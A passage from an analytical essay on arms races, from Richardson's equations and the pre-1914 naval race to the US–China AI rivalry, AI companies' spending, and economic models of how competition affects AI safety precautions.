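$$x = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl}$$

The countries settle at these levels if $ab > kl$, which means fatigue outweighs their reactions to each other. If $kl$ is larger, they move further and further from these levels.

Suppose both countries start with 50 units of arms, with $a = b = 0.3$ and $g = h = 10$. Working in yearly steps, each country has:

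| Year | Mild reactions ($k = l = 0.2$) | Strong reactions ($k = l = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 65 |
| 5 | 70 | 142 |
| 10 | 83 | 289 |
| 20 | 94 | 909 |

Arms level off at 100 when states react mildly, but when states react strongly, arms grow until something outside the model, such as war or bankruptcy, stops the growth.

Countries can race even if neither has a grievance. For example, two content countries ($g = h = -10$) that react strongly to each other disarm if they start with 90 units each but race if they start with 110. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggression is "really only defensiveness".

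Richardson's equations imply a worse outcome than Tullock's formula when effort gets cheaper. Suppose fatigue is proportional to cost and arms become a sixth cheaper, so that $a$ and $b$ fall to 0.25. In the mild case, each country then settles at 200 units instead of 100 and spends two-thirds more than before. If arms become at least a third cheaper, the countries never settle. Richardson's countries only react, without weighing the cost of effort against a prize as Tullock's rivals do. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

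Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. In this version, arms levels always settle. Two identical countries with the numbers above would end up with 33 units each, the same as if they ignored each other. Richardson concluded that this version was inadequate, because arms races do occur. In his equations, escalation comes from fear of the rival's weapons, not from concern about rank alone.

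Richardson tested the main model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, the total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases grew almost exactly in line with the total, as they would in an unstable race. But the test has only four data points, and combining the two alliances' budgets hides whether either alliance reacted to the other. Between 1909 and 1911, the French and Russian budgets rose by 11% and the German and Austrian ones by only 4%.

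Smith notes that domestic causes alone, such as pressure from the arms industry, could produce the same growth. Smith also finds limited evidence for the equations in later data. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are therefore more useful for thinking about arms races than for predicting them.

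### The battleship race

Before the First World War, Britain tried to keep its navy at least as large as the next two largest navies combined. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battle fleet, which it eventually aimed to make two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted Britain to make concessions rather than risk heavy losses in a war with Germany, though he didn't expect to defeat the Royal Navy.

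In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which a leading naval handbook judged equal to two or three ordinary battleships. A country without rivals could have used the design to get the same protection from fewer ships. But Germany decided to match it, and both sides' older battleships lost much of their value.

British shipbuilding plans over the next few years are some of the clearest evidence of one country reacting to another. The Liberal government wanted to spend more on social programmes, and in December 1907 the navy's leadership proposed building only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. In March 1908, Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. By February 1909, the British cabinet had agreed to start four dreadnoughts and to add another four by spring 1910 if necessary. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill had opposed the expansion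 because of its cost. Domestic politics also played a part, since the Conservative opposition, the arms industry and much of the public were demanding eight ships.

Neither country gained much from its spending. Germany's national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and in 1914 its navy still had less than half of Britain's tonnage. The race slowed without a treaty. From 1912, Germany gave priority to its army because Russia was expanding its own forces, so money moved from one rivalry to another. Germany had several rivals, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from this case, and 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) warns that it is misleading to describe the race as the prototype of modern arms races.

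### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the war, the winners began to compete with each other. The United States had announced plans for a fleet of 50 modern battleships, Japan had authorised a programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was planning a dozen new ships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped total tonnage:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
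|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and required the United States to scrap 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, judges that it stopped the race and cut spending on warships. The total of 70 ships overstates the saving, though, because some of the planned ships might never have been built. The US Congress already disliked the expansion plan, and Britain was making large budget cuts.

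Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage, although its navy wanted 70%. Its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, argued that Japan would lose an unlimited race against a much larger economy. The treaty also barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases across much of the Pacific. This made it harder for the American and British fleets to fight near Japan, so Japan could feel safe with fewer ships. The rule on bases resembles the proposal for batch auctions, because both reduce the gain from being ahead.

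According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon came to see a cruiser of that size as the smallest worth having. They competed to build these "treaty cruisers", much as cigarette companies moved their advertising from television to print. But a cruiser is a poor substitute for a battleship, so the countries probably kept a good part of what they saved on battleships.

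Another treaty in 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Italy had already been building cruisers over the weight limit. By the mid-1930s Japan and Italy had renounced the treaties, and navies had begun building battleships again. The battleship limits had held for over a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide.

### Military spending as economies grow

Military spending has mostly taken a shrinking share of output in the United States. If states spent all their productivity gains on competing for rank, that share would grow. According to official budget figures, defence took about 5% of American output in 1950, 14% in 1953 during the Korean War, 9% in 1968, 6% in the mid-1980s and 3% in 2000. Britain's share fell from around a tenth in the early 1950s to 2% in 2016. The long-run rise that Friedman reports depends on starting in 1929, before the Second World War.

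The American economy is now nearly ten times as large as in 1950. On a scale where output in 1950 was 100, output is now about 970, and military spending has risen from 5 to about 30. Military spending has therefore taken about 25 of the extra 870, or 3%. This share is rough because definitions of military spending differ, but almost all of the gain was left for other uses.

Military spending can fall as a share of output without states becoming less competitive. In Tullock's formula, spending depends on the value of the prize. If a secure border is worth no more to a country after its economy doubles, military spending will stay the same and halve as a share of output. Nuclear weapons may also have reduced the return on larger armies, and the end of the Cold War made the prize smaller.

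Military spending's share of world output has recently begun to rise again. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks this spending, puts the 2025 total at $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of output. This is the highest share since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). The table gives SIPRI's figures for some large spenders.

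| | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 | Real change in spending, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | +11% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% | +62% |
| India | 2.5% | 2.3% | +39% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | +118% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | +1,501% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% | +41% |

China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, but over the past decade it has grown only as fast as the economy. Germany's rose mostly because the country devoted a larger share of its output to the military after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the threat more serious. This fits the idea that states respond more to danger than to spare money.

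Arms races may absorb most of a productivity gain in making weapons, even though they absorb only a little of a gain in the economy as a whole. Russia has switched to large numbers of low-cost weapons, including drones, to limit the cost of its war in Ukraine, but its military spending still rose by 5.9% in 2025. The war was expensive for other reasons too, but a state at war has an obvious use for any money it saves on weapons.

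### A lead in AI that feeds on itself

AI could make weapons cheaper and the whole economy more productive. It might also make a small lead much more valuable. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, that compete in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work people can). The United States and China are the obvious candidates for these roles.

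The leader can be ahead in the quality of its technology, in how widely it uses AI (deployment), and in hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology. A richer leader can also buy more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies and catches up. Without the hardware limit and the initial head start, the gaps in technology $T$ and deployment $D$ change according to

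$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \beta D - aT \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = \rho T - bD$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of learning from use, $\rho$ is how much better technology widens use, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the follower catches up. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, the lead grows when $\beta\rho > ab$. This is the same condition that makes Richardson's arms race unstable. With $a = b = 0.2$, a lead fades if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, but ends up growing by about a tenth a year if they are both 0.3.

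Hardware shortages can help the follower by limiting how widely the leader uses AI. But if the leader spends its extra income on more chips and data centres, the shortage becomes a barrier the poorer follower can't overcome. A lead can also grow because better AI speeds up AI research. In the equations, this makes $a$ negative, and the lead then grows however weak the other effects are.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and initial head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap between leader and follower eventually closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Longer head starts made this outcome more common, and 96% of the simulations that reached it involved AI that sped up its own development.

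These fractions aren't probabilities, because the simulations drew the self-improvement term evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values make the lead grow automatically. Most runs therefore had to diverge. Random draws from that range would give about 2,500 runs with self-improvement and 1,500 without. On that basis, roughly 78% of the first group reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the second. The result depends mainly on whether a lead in AI speeds up the leader's further progress by more than rivals can offset by copying.

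Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement but only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier usually worked better, which gives a government that fears falling behind a reason to act before it knows whether the danger is real.

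The model describes how much a state might gain by winning an AI race. It leaves out decisions about how hard to race and assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, so it can't show how racing affects the risk of catastrophe, which other models address. Still, governments that believe a lead would reinforce itself have reason to spend more, because winning would bring a larger gain and a small advantage would matter more.

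### Chip controls and military AI

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad, which weakened the controls.

In Sytsma's simulations the follower uses such controls against the leader, but here the country with the stronger models uses them. In Tullock's contest, raising one rival's costs reduces total spending and leaves the other with more resources to spare. In Richardson's equations, however, the controls could raise spending by adding to China's grievance. The controls also give China a reason to spend more on making its own chips, as it has been doing.

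Both countries are also developing AI for war. In 2023 the American military announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones, within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. China's armed forces aim to complete a general modernisation by 2035, and AI is central to their doctrine.

After years of UN talks in Geneva, governments decided in November 2026 to negotiate rules limiting autonomous weapons. Such rules may be harder to verify than the Washington limits. Inspectors could count and measure battleships, but a software update could let a drone fire without the human approval it previously needed.

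### Are the United States and China in the same race?

Participants' own statements support the case for a single race. The American government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In China, the founder of DeepSeek has named artificial general intelligence as the company's goal, and the head of Alibaba has talked of building superintelligence. The strongest argument, though, is that the same models can write software, plan military operations and find weaknesses in a rival's computer systems, so each country has reason to worry about the other's progress whatever its purpose. If countries learn enough from using AI, one that only wants more productive factories could also end up with the better technology.

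People who doubt this cite the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025, which sets targets for using AI throughout the economy, with adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no date for surpassing human abilities. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans takes nothing from American patients. American companies would be in a hurry even without China, because they compete with one another. As with the defence budgets before 1914, rapid growth on both sides doesn't prove that either is reacting to the other. Smith also cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning about the race metaphor, which is that arms races lack the clear finish line of athletic races.

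The two sides of this debate are partly talking about different things. Military and cyber strength are positional, so the countries are rivals there even if their economic plans differ. Most of AI's economic benefit isn't positional, so both countries can have it at once. The evidence for a single race towards superintelligence is weaker, since company leaders' ambitions don't establish what Beijing is trying to do. Chip controls may make the rivalry more real by making computing power something each country can deny the other.

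Whether rivals want the same thing matters most for safety when a precaution takes time. Testing a weapon until it works reliably can make a country stronger, so rivalry needn't discourage it. But a country that delays a powerful model for six months may lose its lead if its rival is close behind and wants the same thing, so it would want any agreement to slow down to bind both sides. If China mainly wants wider use of existing AI, the United States could delay for longer than its companies' warnings about China suggest. However, neither government can be sure of the other's aims, and Richardson's two contented countries, with 110 units of arms each, still went on to race.

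## Where AI companies' gains go

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026 and spent at least $38 billion. Some of the money went to customers, staff and suppliers, and much of it paid for computing power that customers wanted to use, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that rivalry absorbed the money.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

The figures for Anthropic below come from its stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Those for OpenAI come from press reports of what it told investors, summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

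| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |

The adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, about $2 billion to match employees' charitable donations. The revenue comparison makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

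Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blames computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term deals. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes that had risen in value. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. In 2025 it spent about $34 billion and had revenue of about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

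Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

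The largest cloud companies build most of the data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that the cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and now takes most of their operating profits.

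Only part of this is the cost of a race between frontier AI companies. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other uses include choosing what people see on Instagram and running models that anyone can download.

### Serving customers, research and training

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, R&D had the larger share.

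OpenAI's spending on compute rose both for research and development and for serving customers. Compute for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024. If the company's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 was split evenly between the two uses, research and development took $8 billion, a rise of 60%. Spending on serving customers must then have risen faster, because that use took less than half of the compute in 2024. These figures are rough because the two years' totals come from different sources.

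Only a small part of the research budget pays for the final training run, the one that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this part at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, training data generated by other models, and models that are never released. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's total computing power, though there are few data on the most recent models.

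The large share spent on experiments makes a lead hard to keep. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns which ideas worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. The spending also creates waste that doesn't appear in the sales figures, because if three companies keep their failed experiments secret, they may each pay for the same failures.

Anthropic's spending in 2025 was weighted more towards research. Epoch AI, using figures from the news site The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Anthropic's total compute bill has since reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, almost three-fifths of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that this bill is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

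After its 17-fold growth, OpenAI was perhaps 10% ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI can't be sure it was ahead at all. This resembles the Red Queen effect, and here too customers gained, because they got far more computing power to use.

### Users, staff and suppliers

AI companies have had a large productivity gain to allocate. In one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work.

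Users got part of the gain through lower prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits "aggressive price cuts" with some of OpenAI's recovery. Anthropic's filing shows that discounts and the lower prices of new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned from the same usage. Because the new models are also better, the price of any given level of ability fell by much more. Rivalry probably helped push prices down, but lower prices are an ordinary benefit to users rather than absorption.

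Customers didn't get the whole saving. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, rose from 33% to 39% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. OpenAI spent the extra margin and a great deal of investors' money on other things.

Some of the gains go to staff. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages. OpenAI's stock pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. It reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But as a share of revenue it fell from about 40% to 26%, so staff are not receiving a growing part of what customers pay.

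When companies bid against each other for the same researchers, each pays more but employs no more talent than before, so from the companies' point of view the money is absorbed. Because the money goes to the researchers, society loses much less than the companies spend, unless high pay draws people away from more useful work.

Suppliers of scarce chips gain in the same way. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Anthropic agreed to rent data centre capacity from xAI, a competing model developer, for up to $15 billion a year.

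Unlike advertising space, companies can make more chips, so most of the extra spending pays for real equipment and electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. The same chips and electricity can be used to answer customers' questions, which is an ordinary cost of business, or to train a model that keeps OpenAI level with Google, which is absorption.

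### Shareholders and the next model

Shareholders in these companies have so far put in much more than they have taken out. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that before going public the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of the year.

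Anthropic can't treat most of this money as spare, because its commitments are about six times the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that it had at the end of September. Its shareholders are not an obvious obstacle to caution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company set up by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

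More of the gains go to developing the next model than to shareholders. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, well above its revenue for the year, and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. Competition for relative advantage accounts for much of this spending, but it is hard to say how much, because a company without rivals would also do research to attract new customers with better models.

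Anthropic's third quarter suggests that an AI company's growth depends heavily on how its models compare with its rivals'. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. PitchBook estimates in *Anthropic* (2026) that a lead on standard ability tests has a half-life of six to twelve months, although it expects switching costs to hold customers for longer. A company that stopped improving its models for a year could therefore expect to lose most of its lead, and probably many customers.

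### Time saved in AI research

AI is also reducing the work that AI research takes, which gives companies time as well as money to allocate. Anthropic uses its model Claude to write more than 80% of its production code, and PitchBook reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

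METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours for the best public models. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are closer to the work of building a model than to deciding whether it is safe to release.

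Suppose a company spends twelve months on a new model: six writing code, three waiting for experiments and three testing. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes three weeks instead of six months. The company can then release the model more than five months earlier with the same testing, or keep the release date and test for over eight months instead of three. But if it tests for longer and its rival chooses the earlier date, it will be five months behind.

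An AI company could also keep its schedule and use the time it saves to try more ideas. Programmers who write code faster can start more experiments, and each experiment needs chips, so saving labour leads to more spending on compute. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 is consistent with this, but growth in the number of customers would also explain it.

Counts of code and agents don't show how long companies test their models, so we have to judge from what the companies plan and do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, and the company claims in a filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If so, it intends to use much of the time saved to keep up with them. However, companies list many possible disasters in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weaker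 evidence than a decision that requires them to give something up.

Anthropic made such a decision a month later. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), although Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that it would not slow down on its own. At the rate METR measures, the length of tasks that AI can do grows by about 30% in six weeks, so the delay is a real use of time for caution, even though Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues meanwhile. It shows that competition doesn't absorb all of the gains, at least at one company that had just raised a great deal of money.

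### Rivalry or expected demand?

The companies might be investing this much simply because they expect people to buy what they make, and a monopolist with the same demand would build data centres too. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Axios reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. As compute got cheaper, people used so much more that total spending rose.

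Demand explains the spending on serving customers better than it explains a research budget larger than revenue. Some direct evidence also shows that the companies watch each other. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI told investors about its large compute advantage over Anthropic. Amodei had complained of "players who are YOLO-ing", meaning taking reckless financial risks, and had said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Anthropic later had to rent expensive capacity at short notice. This suggests that competition punishes restraint, although a company with no rivals would also pay more if it underestimated demand and had to buy chips late.

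AI companies' customers may be buying to keep up with their own rivals. A law firm might buy AI tools because it fears losing clients to firms that have them, just as job applicants on Freelancer.com sent more applications once everyone could send more. The AI companies would then benefit from the sales in the ordinary way, but competition among the law firms would absorb the firms' productivity gains. We can't tell from revenue figures how common this is.

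Investors can stop a race by refusing to fund it, and in autumn 2026 they seemed to be having doubts. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by about a quarter over October and November. Reuters linked a sharp fall in technology shares in early November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. OpenAI had already delayed any stock market listing until 2027.

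Yet Anthropic's record share sale took place during these falls. The shares closed 17% above their initial price on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had argued, using Anthropic as its example, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The falls show that investors could halt the race, but they had not done so by the end of November.

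Growth in compute may slow within a few years anyway. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, they can't keep quadrupling their compute unless total capital spending, already near $1 trillion, more than doubles each year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. A shared shortage of chips would act like the cap on effort in Tullock's contest, letting rivals keep some of their savings.

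*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute even if its customers leave. If demand fell, the company would have to cut spending it had not already committed to by contract, which could include testing.

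## Whether extra resources buy more safety or less

A company that runs short of money may cut its testing, but a company with more money won't necessarily test more. It may spend the extra on releasing its next AI system sooner. In models of AI races, whether extra resources increase safety depends mainly on how many companies are racing and who suffers if something goes wrong.

### A race that the fastest team wins

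Many of these models build on one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses how much safety $s$ to provide, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

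Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. Both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If both were completely safe, A would win. But B could get ahead by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, so A has to cut its own safety to stay in front, and B can then cut further. They stop when A's safety is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Their scores are then level, and one more small cut would win B the race. But B's AI would have only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, so winning would be worth 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. B therefore has no reason to cut further, and A wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

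In general, the winner's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity in this example were 1 instead of 0.5, A's safety would be 0.3 and the chance of a disaster would be 70%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets capability as how fast a firm could go without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. On this reading, extra resources make the race safer only if they widen the gap between A's and B's capabilities. If each gains 0.5, the gap and the risk stay the same. If both capabilities rise by 50%, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.45, A can reach a safety of 0.9, and the risk falls from 40% to 10%. This assumes that complete safety slows a firm by the same amount however powerful the AI is. If an AI that was 50% more capable needed 50% more precautions, the risk would stay at 40%.

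Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.5.

| Chance of a disaster | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 40% | 25% | 70% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 58% | 50% | 75% |
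| Teams know everyone's | 30% | 54% | 52% | 75% |

At both levels of enmity, the race is more dangerous with five teams than with two, whatever the teams know. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that part of this result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. When luck matters more, it is often safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, because teams that find they are far apart compete less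 hard. The paper also considers the case where the losers' AI might cause disasters, in which each team can rely on the others' precautions and take fewer of its own.

### A critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses the effect of extra resources most directly. In the paper, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first, while safety delays AGI but reduces the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

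When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

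Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more.

An invented example shows how the effect can change sign. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if it is safe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. The chance of a catastrophe, $d$, is half the share of resources that the winner spent on speed. If $n$ firms all make the same choice, the arrival of AGI is worth on average

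$$\frac{100\,(1-d)}{n} - 100\,d$$

to each of them. Firms that divide their resources equally between speed and safety face a 25% risk. The arrival of AGI is then worth 12.5 to each of two firms, nothing to each of three, and −12.5 to each of six.

Each firm wants to build AGI first, but it also cares when AGI arrives, whoever builds it. With two firms, AGI is worth having, so each wants it sooner and has an extra reason to hurry. With six firms, each wants it later and has a reason to hold back. If every firm gets ten times the resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does, so each firm's influence over the date matters less. This weakens the two firms' reason to hurry, so they spend a larger share on safety. It also weakens the six firms' reason to hold back, so they spend a larger share on speed.

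The table shows the chance of a catastrophe once every firm has chosen its best split between safety and speed, if firms discount the future by 10% a year. The columns differ in how long a firm would take, on average, to finish if it worked alone and spent everything on speed.

| | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 firms** | 24.7% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| **3 firms** | 25% | 25% | 25% |
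| **6 firms** | 25.8% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

If the six firms in the middle column merged into two with the same total resources, the risk would fall from 28% to 22%. The number of firms therefore matters more here than a tenfold increase in what each can spend. Dziuda similarly suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support them so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

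It is hard to tell which side of the critical number the AI industry is on, because nobody has a good estimate of the prize or of each firm's loss from a catastrophe. In the example, the critical number is 2 plus the prize divided by that loss, so it is 3 if the two are equal, 12 if the loss is a tenth of the prize, and 2.1 if the loss is ten times the prize. The University of Chicago article suggests that the model helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. But leaders would also do this if they thought AI was dangerous and still expected it to benefit their companies on balance.

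The example also assumes that risk depends on the share of resources firms spend on safety. When the six firms in the middle column get ten times the resources, that share falls from 44% to 42%, but the amount they spend on safety rises more than ninefold. If risk depended on the amount instead, a large enough increase in resources would make AGI safer with any number of firms.

Models also disagree about the number of firms. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals are usually the most dangerous number and that further rivals make everyone more careful. In this earlier model by one of the same economists, the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. When $N$ players are equally careful, the amount by which a slight loosening improves one player's chance of winning is proportional to

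$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

This is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its precautions endangers everyone, including itself, even if it loses the contest. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join. Polborn's assumption fits an experiment that could go wrong in any laboratory, while Armstrong and colleagues' fits a danger that comes only from the first AI of its kind.

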